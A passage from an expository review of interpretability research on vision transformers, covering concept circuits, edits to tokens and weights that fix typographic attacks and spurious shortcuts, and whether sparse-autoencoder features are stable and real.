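The sum is the total that $s$ writes in the layers $L_{st}$ between the two features, and the dot product measures how well this total matches the input direction that activates $t$. Suppose "wheels" writes $(0.5, 0)$ in one layer and $(0.5, 1)$ in the next, and the input direction for "school bus" is $(1, 0.5)$. The total is $(1, 1)$, so the weight is $1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 = 1.5$.

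Because of superposition, two features can have a large weight by accident. Chen, Li and Peng therefore multiply the weight by how often both features are active together:

$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_s > 0)\,\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\right] w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations. If "wheels" and "school bus" are active together in 20% of cases, the final weight is 0.3. The result is a global circuit, which is meant to describe the model's general habits. It does depend on data through the co-activation rate, though not on any single image.

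To test it, they took 50 random ImageNet classes, set the ten concepts with the strongest connections for each class to their average values, and measured the model's accuracy. They did the same with random concepts, and with the top ten chosen by the weights alone or by co-activation alone.

| Model | Unchanged | Weight and co-activation | Weight alone | Co-activation alone | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
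| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Supervised | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Ablating random concepts is a weak baseline because a randomly chosen concept may hardly be active on images of the class, so removing it changes little. Choosing concepts by co-activation alone is a stricter baseline because those concepts are often active. The full method lowers accuracy more than co-activation alone in all three models, so the weights add information about what the model relies on, though the additional drop in DINO is only 0.10. Random ablation raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths mean little here.

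The experiment shows that the selected concepts matter for the answer, but not that "wheels" affects the answer by activating "school bus". Ablating "wheels" would lower accuracy even if it affected the answer in some other way. Chen, Li and Peng acknowledge that the global graphs do not fully capture causal relations.

For a single image, they trace a separate circuit from the activations and gradients of that run, then keep only the most influential concepts and edges. On a photograph of a school bus, CLIP's circuit runs from colours and textures ("blue", "grid") to parts ("wheels", "windows") and then to "working vehicle" and "school bus". They evaluated these circuits with the faithfulness formula above. On CLIP, the circuits outperformed those built from sparse autoencoders of the same size by an average of 24.4% in faithfulness and 22.1% in completeness. A transcoder learns what the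 MLPs do, so its features plausibly fit the model's steps better than features that only describe the model's states.

The global weights can also reveal unwanted shortcuts. Chen, Li and Peng looked for concepts with a strong connection to a class that are rarely active on its images, and found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. Earlier researchers had already identified both. However, when they build the global circuit, they treat a large weight between concepts that rarely occur together as accidental interference. The same pattern can thus count as noise or as a discovery, and an intervention is needed to tell which it is. (The next section deals with removing such shortcuts.)

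### From concrete concepts to abstract ones

All these circuits seem to move from simple properties to objects. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Visual Mind*, organise their concepts in advance to study this progression. Their toolbox, ViSAE, has a set of probing images and a list of concepts at four levels, which they compare to areas of the brain's visual system:

- primitive, such as "red" and "edges"
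- intermediate, such as "striped" and "wooden"
- object, such as "cat" and "wings"
- scene, such as "jump" and "above"

They train a sparse autoencoder on the probing images and use CLIP to match its atoms to the listed concepts. To trace a circuit, they set one concept to zero in a layer, rebuild the hidden state, and pass it through the next block. They then encode the result and see which concepts have weakened. If removing "vehicle" weakens "bus", they draw an arrow from "vehicle" to "bus".

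This is a real intervention rather than an estimate from gradients. For a school bus, the traced concepts begin with colours such as yellow and grey, followed by "grid" and "round", then "vehicle", "lights" and "sign", and finally "bus", "stop sign" and "flashing lights". But the circuit also includes "trees" and "background", so a concept can pass from layer to layer without obviously being part of a school bus. The similarity of Kim and colleagues' vectors also points to a problem with measuring drops in the next layer. If "yellow" is present in two neighbouring layers, removing it from the first will usually lower it in the second, simply because the residual stream would have carried it there.

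Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, propose that a model recognises something with no appearance of its own, such as anger, through a concrete cue. A picture of a face with flames might activate "fire" and "face", which then lead to "angry". The title refers to metonymy, the use of one thing to stand for a related one, as when "the crown" stands for a monarch.

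Ding and colleagues used published ratings to choose 1,355 words that people judge to be fairly abstract but easy to picture, such as "chemistry", which test tubes can represent. They collected 269,610 icons for these words and had GPT-5-nano list the things visible in them. For the circuit analysis, they used 100 concepts with ten icons each in three groups: icons without the target word, icons that mostly consist of it, and icons that combine it with other elements.

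They trained an ordinary transcoder for each layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 and traced positive contributions back from the abstract word's score. To measure a node's importance, they pass credit backwards through the circuit:

$$\mathrm{MF}(s) = \sum_{t} \frac{A_{s \to t}}{\sum_{s'} A_{s' \to t}}\,\mathrm{MF}(t)$$

Here $A_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the edge from $s$ to $t$, MF stands for MassFlow, and the output starts with a value of 1. If "angry" gets 3 units from "fire" and 1 from "face", then "fire" receives 0.75 and "face" receives 0.25. If "red" supplies half the input of "fire" and none of "face", it receives half of 0.75, which is 0.375.

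The results fit the proposal only in part. Colours, shapes and other perceptual features dominated at every depth, although the share of objects, abstract ideas and text gradually increased. The early and middle layers received most of the credit. Some routes passed mainly through objects, but others remained perceptual up to the output. Along some routes, the nodes' similarity in meaning to the target peaked early, or fell and rose again, instead of rising steadily. When an icon spelled out the target word, CLIP used a distinct route from simple visual features to text. In one case, features such as "black" and "stroke" led to "font" and then to "bang". DINO showed similar changes with depth but a much weaker text route.

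Ding and colleagues then added random noise to the features on the most important routes. Fairly strong noise on features that held half the MassFlow reduced the probability of the correct word by a factor of about seven. The same noise on a matched random set of features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. In a separate test, the circuit alone did not restore the word's score, but adding back 3% to 4% of the most active features outside it almost did. These tests strongly suggest that the features matter for recognising the concept.

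It is less certain that these features matter because they mean "fire". To name a feature, Ding and colleagues measured which listed concepts its activation correlated with, then excluded every concept that GPT-5-nano had not seen in the current icon. A feature therefore can't be named after something absent from the icon, even if that name describes the feature better. Three annotators also judged 300 strong links between a concrete concept and its target. Of the links with a majority verdict, 74.6% had a specific relation to the target, including 45.6% that were metonymic. When the researchers paired the concrete concepts with the wrong targets, only 22.9% had such a relation. But designers put flames in an icon for anger because flames suggest anger, so almost anything visible in the icon may be related to the target. A stricter control would have used concepts from the same icons that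 had little MassFlow.

Ding and colleagues also argue that these links don't simply come from words that appear together in training captions. A concrete concept's importance correlated only weakly (about 0.07) with how strongly its word was associated with the target word in a large set of captions. This rules out a simple explanation based on text alone, but the test doesn't cover links learned from images paired with captions. CLIP trains on such pairs, so a picture of flames captioned "angry" would teach the link without the word "fire" ever appearing.

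### What happens to the tokens

The concept circuits support the idea that vision transformers compute intermediate results, but these results mostly apply to the image as a whole. Ding and colleagues average activations over patches, Kim and colleagues average them over tokens, and Chen, Li and Peng sum the edges between two concepts across all token positions. Vi-CD doesn't have a separate node for each token either, since it treats a head's output on all patches as one contribution.

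Without averaging across tokens, the graph of connections between concepts would be too large to read. A ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, so if 35 concepts are active on each, each layer has 6,895 active concepts, and there are more than 47 million possible connections between two layers. Averaging also made Kim and colleagues' calculation about 200 times faster.

Summing a concept's effects over tokens may lose little when a photograph has a single apple in the middle, but it can hide opposite effects. Suppose "yellow" on the side of a bus raises "school bus" by 2, while "yellow" on a nearby taxi lowers it by 2. The edge from "yellow" to "school bus" then has a total weight of 0, and a method that removes weak edges will delete it. The circuit would then show no use of the colour, even though the model used it twice, in different ways.

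Transcoders are also limited because they imitate MLPs, and an MLP works on one token at a time. A feature on a wheel's patch writes only to that patch's residual stream. To reach the class token, the information must pass through the value map of an attention head, which can change the vector's direction or drop part of it. The global weight $w_{s \to t}$ has no term for this step. It compares the vector that "wheels" writes with the direction that activates "school bus" as if both features were on the same token. Chen, Li and Peng note that their transcoders mainly capture MLP pathways and reflect attention only indirectly. The residual replacement model includes the effects of attention in its gradients, but it doesn't show which token attended to which.

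An arrow from "wheels" to "school bus" is therefore consistent with different accounts of what the tokens represent. The patches on the bus may have exchanged information early on, so that each represented a bus before the class token attended to them. Or each patch may have represented only its own part of the bus, with the class token combining wheels, windows and yellow paint near the end. Editing the wheel patches in a late layer could change the answer in the second case but might do nothing in the first. Even so, the two circuits could look the same after summing over positions.

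## Does editing concepts change the answer as predicted?

If the model uses a patch token to represent a car, then editing the token to represent an aeroplane should change the answer in a way researchers can predict. This is a harder test than finding a readable name for the token. Editing is also useful in practice, because someone who can find the concept behind an error might be able to fix the error without retraining the model.

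### Two kinds of edit and three criteria

Researchers can edit either hidden states or weights. Editing a hidden state changes one or more tokens during a single run only. Editing the weights changes how the model processes every later image, including images unrelated to the error being corrected. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) evaluates weight edits by three criteria. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the answer that a model with weights $\theta$ gives for image $x$, let $y$ be the correct answer, and let $\theta'$ be the edited weights.

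- Reliability: the edited model is right about the image that prompted the edit, so $f(x;\theta') = y$.
- Generality: it is also right about similar images, so $f(x';\theta') = y'$ for any $x'$ close to $x$.
- Locality: its answers for unrelated images stay the same, so $f(x';\theta') = f(x';\theta)$.

Suppose a model mistakes a volleyball for a basketball in one photograph. An edit that makes it answer "volleyball" for every image is reliable and general, but not local. If the model instead memorises the correct answer for that photograph, the edit is reliable and local but doesn't generalise to other images of volleyballs.

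Locality is easy to overestimate because most ImageNet validation images are far from the model's decision boundary, so even a careless edit doesn't change its answers for them. Yang and colleagues therefore measured locality on 2,071 images close to the boundary.

The same criteria work for hidden states when a fixed rule selects the tokens to edit, because researchers can apply the rule to any image. As with any intervention, they also need to compare the result with that of random edits of the same size.

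### Three edits guided by token names

Chen and colleagues tested the token names from their attention-free readout with three edits to CLIP ViT-B/32.

The first edit dealt with typographic attacks. The test images were 100 satellite photographs of forest, each with a pasted-on white box containing the word "ocean" in black. CLIP had to choose between ocean, forest, runway, parking and residential. At each layer, the edit replaced every token whose name was on a list of 13 phrases, such as "word" and "a line of text", with a vector of zeros. The control zeroed the same number of random tokens.

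| Images and answer | No edit | Random tokens zeroed | "Text" tokens zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, read as forest | 94% | 97% | 97% |
| Attacked, read as forest | 1% | 17% | 98% |
| Attacked, read as ocean | 99% | 82% | 0% |

The edit was small, zeroing an average of 0.53 of the 50 tokens per layer, or about six across all layers. It did not affect the clean images.

They repeated the test on 500 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, each with the name of another class pasted on. Accuracy on these attacked images rose from 54.0% to 88.8%, or to 89.2% when the readout averaged over noisy copies of the token, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Zeroing random tokens instead lowered accuracy on the attacked images to 51.8%. Chen and colleagues compare their gain of 35.2 percentage points with the 4.9 points of an earlier method by Hernandez and colleagues, but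 the two gains are hard to compare because the earlier model classified only 69.9% of clean images correctly.

In the second edit, Chen and colleagues took photographs that CLIP classified as highways and replaced the tokens labelled with any of 23 vehicle words. The replacements came from the same layer in photographs of aeroplanes and had labels such as "jet". If CLIP combines "concrete" with "aeroplane", it should now classify the photographs as airports. It did so for 73% of them, or 95% with noise in the readout, compared with 18% when they replaced random tokens. With noise, the edit replaced about two tokens per layer on average, but six in layer 11.

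The third edit aimed to remove a spurious correlation, in which a cue is correlated with the label in the training data but doesn't define it. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, grey hair is correlated with being male. Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's class token to recognise grey hair. They then trained another while zeroing every patch token in layer 12 except those named with one of seven hair terms, and applied the same edit during testing. With noise in the readout, this zeroed an average of 43.6 of the 49 patch tokens.

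| Group | No edit | Edited | Edited, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, grey hair | 99.67% | 97.23% | 97.23% |
| Men, other hair | 15.85% | 74.01% | 74.80% |
| Women, grey hair | 19.68% | 58.00% | 66.56% |
| Women, other hair | 99.67% | 98.29% | 97.80% |
| Weighted average | 58.22% | 81.66% | 83.91% |

The unedited classifier evidently relied mostly on gender, labelling nearly all men as grey-haired and nearly all women as not grey-haired. The edit corrected much of this, but the classifier still mislabelled a third of the grey-haired women.

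### Why a zeroed token passes nothing on

Two of the three edits depend on zero vectors. Chen and colleagues are right that a zeroed token passes no information to other tokens. They attribute this to its dot product with each of them being zero, but a dot product of zero does not give an attention weight of zero.

Suppose a token attends to three others with scores of 2, 1 and 0, where the last belongs to the zeroed token. The softmax gives the zeroed token a weight of

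$$\frac{e^0}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} = \frac{1}{7.39 + 2.72 + 1} = 0.09$$

or about 9%. If the other two scores were −1 and −2, the zeroed token would get 67%, more than the other two combined.

The argument still holds because attention multiplies each weight by the token's value, and a linear value map turns a zero vector into a zero vector. The zeroed token therefore contributes $0.09 \times \mathbf{0} = \mathbf{0}$.

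In CLIP the details are slightly different, because layer normalisation comes before attention. It computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}) = \boldsymbol{\gamma} \odot \frac{\mathbf{z} - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \boldsymbol{\beta}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the vector's coordinates, $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For a zero vector the fraction is zero, which leaves $\boldsymbol{\beta}$. The key and the value then come from $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, so in general neither the score nor the value is zero. But the value is the same for every image, and so it carries nothing about this one.

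A zeroed token still takes attention from the other tokens. Without the third token, the other two would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. With the zeroed token present, they get 0.67 and 0.24, so their contributions shrink by 9%. This hardly matters when an edit zeroes half a token per layer on average, but it could matter a lot in the hair experiment, where 44 zeroed patches would take 88% of the class token's attention if it gave all 50 tokens equal scores.

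A zeroed token does not stay empty, because in the next block it attends to other tokens and takes in a mixture of their contents. If a neighbouring token still holds the pasted word, some of that content can return. This is a good reason to check the names again at every layer, as Chen and colleagues did.

### From a successful edit to the meaning of a token

The results for text and cars show that the names select tokens that the answer depends on. The differences, 98% against 17% and 95% against 18%, are too large to be plausibly explained by chance, even though the satellite dataset has only 100 images per class. It is less certain that the edits worked because the tokens represent the concepts they are named after.

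Zeroing a token deletes everything in it, so if a token over the pasted box holds "letters", "white rectangle" and "ocean" at once, the experiment cannot show which of these misled the model. The token's name may have served only to find the box. Jiang and colleagues made CLIP resistant to typographic attacks by moving outlier tokens onto the patches with text, which required only the text's location. Żukowska and colleagues achieved the same resistance by removing a text direction along the edges of a circuit. Since edits to such different units all repair the same error, a successful repair is weak evidence for any one account of how the model stores text. A stricter control for the names would zero all tokens under the white box without reading them.

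The misleading content can also spread to tokens with other names. In one attacked photograph, Chen and colleagues found tokens that attended to the word "ocean" and were interpreted as "lake-blue". No phrase on their list would have matched these tokens. The edit still worked, perhaps because it removed the text tokens before much of the misleading content had spread.

Replacing tokens raises a different problem, because the new token carries context from its original photograph. The aeroplane tokens came from photographs of aeroplanes, many presumably on the ground at airports. Late patch tokens often hold information about the whole scene, so a token from layer 11 named "jet" may already contain "airport". In that case, the edit would have inserted the answer directly, without CLIP having to combine aeroplanes with concrete. One could test this by inserting tokens with other names, such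 as "runway", from the same photographs. If those also changed CLIP's answer from "highway" to "airport", the name "jet" would not explain the result.

The hair experiment gives the weakest support for the names, since Chen and colleagues report no random control for it. The edit changed patch tokens at layer 12, just before the last block, but left the class token alone. That token had already collected information from the whole face over eleven blocks. Zeroing nine-tenths of the patches might reduce what the last block adds about gender, regardless of which patches remain. Keeping five or six random patches and retraining the classifier would test this. The list of hair terms also includes "gray" on its own, so the edit could keep a patch of grey wall.

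The word lists limit how far the results generalise. Chen and colleagues point out that their method does not require knowing which word an attacker will use. But their list includes "black text over white background", which describes exactly how they made the attack. They did not test coloured or handwritten words, or any model other than ViT-B/32.

Adding noise to the readout raised the airport rate from 73% to 95% with the same model and photographs. This could be evidence for the names, if averaging corrects wrong names and better names lead to better edits. But the noisy readout may have raised the rate just by selecting more tokens, and Chen and colleagues report the number of replaced tokens only for the version with noise.

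### Changing one concept and keeping the rest

If concepts are directions, a researcher can change one of them and leave the rest of the token alone. With $u_k$ for the current amount of concept $k$, $\mathbf{d}_k$ for its direction and $u_k'$ for the new amount, the edit is

$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{z} + (u_k' - u_k)\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

Setting $u_k'$ to zero or to the concept's average ablates the concept. For example, zeroing "letters" in a token with 3 units of "letters" and 2 of "white" would remove the "letters" and keep the 2 units of "white".

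Chen, Li and Peng used this kind of edit on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds in which most birds appear against their usual background. A linear classifier on top of CLIP ViT-B/32 correctly classified about 98% of land birds on land but only 48% of water birds on land. To find the background concepts, they traced one circuit from training images with land backgrounds and another from images with water. They assumed that concepts in both circuits identify the bird and that concepts in only one belong to the background, then set the background concepts to their average values. For example, if the land circuit contains "beak", "wing" and "trees" and the water circuit contains "beak", "wing" and "waves", the edit sets "trees" and "waves" to their averages.

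| Edit | Land birds on land | Water birds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Sparse autoencoder, BatchTopK variant | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Random active concepts | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder circuits | 0.95 | 0.71 |

SpLiCE works on the model's final output, and a person chooses the land concepts to remove, such as "bamboo" and "forest". The autoencoders and the transcoder used the same selection rule, dictionary size and sparsity, so the transcoder's advantage over the autoencoders probably comes from its features. This fits its better faithfulness scores. The random control is stricter than most because it removes highly active concepts.

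The transcoder edit raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for water birds on land and lowered it by 3 for land birds. A general bias towards "water bird" could also produce this large gain and small loss. Before the edit, the model misclassified half of the water birds on land, many perhaps only narrowly, while it probably classified most land birds correctly by a wide margin. Shifting the decision boundary a little would then correct many water birds and misclassify few additional land birds.

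The selection rule might even create such a bias. Images with land backgrounds mostly show land birds, so a concept specific to land birds could appear only in the land circuit, and the rule would then remove it as background. Accuracy on land birds on water would help to settle this, because it should rise if the edit reduces the model's reliance on the background and fall if the edit merely favours "water bird". Chen, Li and Peng report results only for the two groups on land.

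Li and colleagues demonstrate their ViSAE toolbox on one image of a water bird that CLIP classified as a land bird with 54% confidence. The four most active concepts were "bird" (7.09), "water" (3.90), "tree" (2.53) and "rock" (2.46). Raising the activations of "tree" and "rock" to 5 increased the confidence in "land bird" to 94%, while setting both to zero changed the answer to "water bird" with 89% confidence. Shifting the prediction in both directions is better evidence than a single ablation. But "water" was still active after the edit, so the edit may have only replaced one background cue with another.

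### Removing a shortcut from a classifier

Kim and colleagues made a smaller edit in their residual replacement model. They chose seven ImageNet classes for which earlier researchers had reported spurious correlations, such as freight cars with graffiti. For each class, they looked at the circuit of one image containing the spurious cue, picked out the atom for that cue, and ablated it.

They then used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the class score separates photographs of the class from photographs that show only the cue. For freight cars, this is the chance that a random photograph of a freight car scores higher than a random photograph of graffiti without one. The average over classes rose from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, an existing method that analyses the whole training set of each class, reached 0.917, so one atom from one image achieved about four-fifths of SpuFix's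 improvement. This is good evidence that the atom affects the class score in other images too.

Accuracy on the full ImageNet set fell only from 0.849 to 0.848, but this is weak evidence that the edit was local, because the seven classes make up just 0.7% of the images. If the entire 0.1-point loss fell on them, their accuracy would have dropped by about 14 points. Separate figures for the seven classes would show whether the model still recognises freight cars without graffiti.

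### Editing what a model describes

Vision-language models make side effects easier to see, because an edit can change one part of a description and leave the rest unchanged. Lim, Choi and colleagues (*VisualScratchpad*, 2026) train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP ViT-L and use it to edit what the image encoder passes to a language model. To find the atoms behind a word in the answer, they weight each atom's activation on a patch by the attention from that word to the patch. They keep the top 20 atoms for each word and group those that are active for the same words.

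In one caption, four topics each had their own group of atoms. Setting one group to zero removed that topic from the caption and left the unrelated content intact. The atoms are removed in groups because related atoms overlap in meaning, so a concept can return through another atom if only one is ablated. So an edit may fail because it removed too little of a concept, even though the model uses that concept.

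Lim and colleagues also corrected an error in LLaVA-NeXT-8B, which had described an elderly person with a walker as sitting. The atoms for "wheelchair" and "sitting" were active, and removing them changed the answer to "standing". In a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, the model described a duck at first, then a rabbit after they removed the duck atoms and strengthened the rabbit ones. Both changes matched what the atoms' names predict. But these are selected cases, and the question about the elderly person offered only two answers, so weakening one was likely to produce the other.

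Linear probes can supply the directions too. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports examples in which adding a probe's direction to the hidden states changed the targeted concept in the model's description, while the rest stayed accurate. The model therefore responds to some directions that probes find. In the counting experiment, by contrast, patching tokens in the final layers had no effect, even though probes could read them.

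Changing a direction throughout an image offers no control over where the change appears. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that one such method, VisionSAE, can remove broad concepts but has trouble replacing them. The new concept often appears on top of the old one, or unrelated parts of the image change. The paper's own method, VISTA, scored 1.46 for replacement on DINOv2, compared with 0.99 for a version of PatchSAE adapted for editing. For removal, VISTA scored 1.43, compared with 1.06 for VisionSAE. Removing the old concept and then adding the new one did worse than a single edit to the whole image.

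By replacing tokens, Chen and colleagues could choose exactly which patches to change, but they had to replace everything in those patches. Changing one direction on selected patches would in principle give control over both which patches change and what changes in them, if the concept is located in those patches. That may not be true of relations such as left and right, which some models store partly in background tokens.

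### Editing the weights

Yang and colleagues wanted to correct a vision transformer's error from a single labelled example. Retraining all the weights on one image would probably spoil other answers, so they change only a few:

$$\theta' = \theta + \mathbf{m} \odot \Delta\theta$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change ordinary fine-tuning would make, and the mask $\mathbf{m}$ contains a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for the rest.

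To choose which layers the mask could select for editing, they took 100 photographs of volleyball that a ViT-B/16 mistook for basketball. They fine-tuned either the attention layers or the MLPs in three neighbouring blocks at a time. Changing the attention layers damaged locality, while changing the MLPs of blocks 8 to 10 gave the best balance between generality and locality.

For each error, a second network then chooses which weights in those MLPs to fine-tune. To train it without a large collection of real errors, Yang and colleagues pasted a small piece of one image onto another, which tends to disturb the model's prediction. The second network learned to pick weights that restore the original prediction when fine-tuned, with a penalty for picking many.

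They tested the method on 2,354 photographs from Flickr, most of which the model probably misclassified, and 1,952 generated images in the style of oil paintings or under stage lighting. Each test edited the model on one image and measured whether the edit also corrected the others in its group (generality). Almost every method they compared could correct the single error, but few could also correct related images while leaving predictions on unrelated ones unchanged (locality). Their own method gave the best trade-off between generality and locality while changing between 0.83% and 12.4% of the model's weights.

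As a control, random masks of the same size did about as well as a simple form of regularised fine-tuning. They became significantly worse than the learned masks only when the edit changed less than 1.65% of the weights. The learned masks overlapped substantially for errors of the same kind and much less for different kinds, so they seem to depend on the error. Nobody has named what the chosen weights represent, and the method doesn't require it.

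Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, object that methods like this borrow their focus on MLPs from language models. They found that attention layers influence a vision transformer's predictions more strongly than MLPs do, which agrees with Gandelsman and colleagues' finding that MLPs contribute little directly in CLIP. Huang and colleagues' method identifies the attention heads most responsible for an error and removes the corresponding features. It also learns a matrix that adjusts the image's representation to protect unrelated answers. They report better generality and locality than existing methods.

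This result is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that editing attention layers harmed locality, if attention matters more but needs a more precise edit. Changing a layer that strongly influences all predictions can spoil many of them. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned whole attention layers, whereas Huang and colleagues remove selected features from selected heads. Yang and colleagues also cite work on language models suggesting that where a model stores a fact is not a reliable guide to where to edit it. The success of an edit in block 9 therefore does not show that block 9 holds the concept.

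Other work also suggests that a few heads can strongly affect a model's output. In an example from *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023), a model's top two predictions for a photograph of an overskirt, a kind of garment, were types of fence. In one head of layer 11, the class token attended strongly to a fence in the background, and removing that head sharply raised the probability of "overskirt". In *Head Pursuit* (2025), Basile, Maiorca and colleagues found that editing about 1% of the heads in text-generating models was enough to suppress or strengthen a chosen concept in the output, including in image classification and captioning.

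Yang and colleagues' method needs an example of the error and its correct label, but a person doesn't have to know which concept caused the mistake. For an edit guided by names, a person must know which concept to target but doesn't need labelled mistakes. Chen and colleagues could write the rule "zero any token that reads as text" this way, but the rule depends on the readout finding the right tokens.

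## Are the concepts found real features of the model?

A rule such as "zero any token that reads as text" works only if "text" matches something the model computes. Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's patch tokens has an atom that is active on car wheels, and an analyst calls it "wheel". This could be a mistake in two ways. The atom may match a single variable in the model, but one that responds to any dark circle, including plates and camera lenses. Or the model may compute "round" and "metal" separately, and the autoencoder may have merged them because one active atom gives a sparser code than two. A better name would fix the first mistake but not the second, because in the second case the model has no single variable to name.

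Before an atom counts as a feature of the model, it should pass four tests:

- The same atom returns when someone trains the autoencoder again.
- It does better than atoms from a random baseline.
- Its name predicts where it is active on new images.
- The model uses it.

Reruns and baselines mainly test whether an atom is an artifact of the method. Predicting an atom's activity from its name tests whether the name fits, and a name can fit well even if the method invented the atom. For example, if the method merged the model's separate features for "round" and "metal" into one atom named "wheel", that atom would be active on almost every wheel, and the word "wheel" would predict its activity well.

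### Training the autoencoder again

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets the starting weights. Dictionaries of about 131,000 atoms for an MLP in the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their atoms across seeds. Learned features varied with the seed in three language models, and more so for TopK autoencoders than for ReLU autoencoders. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space of hidden states, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

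Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same instability in vision models. They trained each type of dictionary four times with different seeds. They then paired every atom $\mathbf{d}_k$ from one run with an atom from another, choosing the pairing $\Pi$ that gave the best overall match, and averaged the cosine similarities of the $m$ pairs:

$$\text{stability} = \max_{\Pi}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{d}_k \cdot \mathbf{d}'_{\Pi(k)}$$

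A score of 1 means that both runs found the same atoms. The table gives the results for dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2. Convex NMF is an older method of factorising data. The last row shows the paper's own method.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU autoencoder | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
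| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

As in language models, ReLU was more stable than TopK. In one comparison, the second most important atom for "rabbit" had a similarity of only 0.58 to its best match in the other run. Fel and colleagues take a score near 0.5 to mean, roughly, that half the concepts reappear and the other half are new. But the score is an average, so it would be the same if every atom had a mediocre match and none reappeared. The distribution of similarities would distinguish these cases.

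An atom found in one run but not in another may still be a real feature. Suppose a layer has 10,000 real features and each run finds a random 3,000 of them. Two runs would share only about 900 atoms, or 30%, even though every atom is real. More runs would help distinguish this case from one where many atoms are artifacts of the method. If all the atoms are real, ten runs would find nearly all the features, and only about 3% of the atoms in the next run would be new ($0.7^{10} = 0.028$). If the method produces artifacts, new atoms should keep appearing.

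### Building atoms from real hidden states

A standard autoencoder can place an atom anywhere in the space, including in directions where the model never puts a token. The archetypal autoencoder of Fel and colleagues removes most of this freedom. It summarises the hidden states as 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of $C$, and builds the dictionary from them:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of cluster centres. The "relaxed" version adds $\Lambda$, which lets each atom move a limited distance from this average. *Into the Rabbit Hull* used the same kind of constraint for its DINOv2 dictionary.

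The relaxed version is as stable as convex NMF and reconstructs the hidden states almost as well as TopK. However, the design may guarantee some of this stability. In the published pseudocode, the cluster centres stay fixed and $W$ starts as an identity matrix, so each atom starts on the corresponding centre. If two runs use the same centres, they start with identical dictionaries and would score a perfect 1 for stability even if training changed nothing. A fairer test would compute new centres for every run, from different images, and start $W$ at random.

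Two other results are harder to explain by a shared starting point. The first involves the class rows in a supervised vision transformer's output matrix, which are directions the model certainly uses. Fel and colleagues found the atom closest to each row and averaged the similarities over all classes. With 32,000 atoms, the average was 0.29 for TopK and 0.50 for the relaxed archetypal autoencoder.

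The second test used twelve sets of artificial images, each image a collage of four objects such as gems. The dictionary had exactly as many atoms as there were kinds of object (9 to 20), and the score was how accurately the best atom for each object detected it. On the same vision transformer, TopK scored 0.83 and the archetypal versions scored 0.96. The TopK score is weaker than it looks because, if all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" is right 56% of the time with 9 kinds of object and 80% with 20. The archetypal atoms therefore seem to recover more of what is in the images. But both tests involve classes or whole objects, so they don't show whether the dictionary's atoms for shadows or petal edges are equally sound.

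### Dictionaries with random parts

If training discovers a model's features, a trained dictionary should clearly beat one made of random directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report that on the usual measures it often does not. Their main experiments used two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared fully trained autoencoders with three handicapped versions:

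- In the frozen decoder, the atoms keep their random starting directions and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each atom responds to, and the autoencoder learns only the activation thresholds and the atoms' directions.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each atom can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The interpretability test had one language model describe each atom from the texts that activated it most, and another use the description to guess which new texts would activate it. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Atoms from a fully trained BatchTopK sparse autoencoder, which fixes the average number of active atoms over a batch, scored 0.90, and soft-frozen atoms scored 0.88. In a test of how well a single atom detects a concept such as sentiment, frozen-decoder and fully trained atoms both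 scored 0.70.

In the third test, the researchers edited what the model represented about a word. In a sentence such as "Paris is in France", they replaced some of the atoms' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", to try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74, soft-frozen ones scored up to 0.78, and completely random atoms scored 0.57 to 0.62. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the atoms are the model's own features, at least when the edit can combine many atoms. Gemma's hidden states have 2,304 coordinates and the dictionary had 73,728 atoms, so even random atoms can add up to almost any change.

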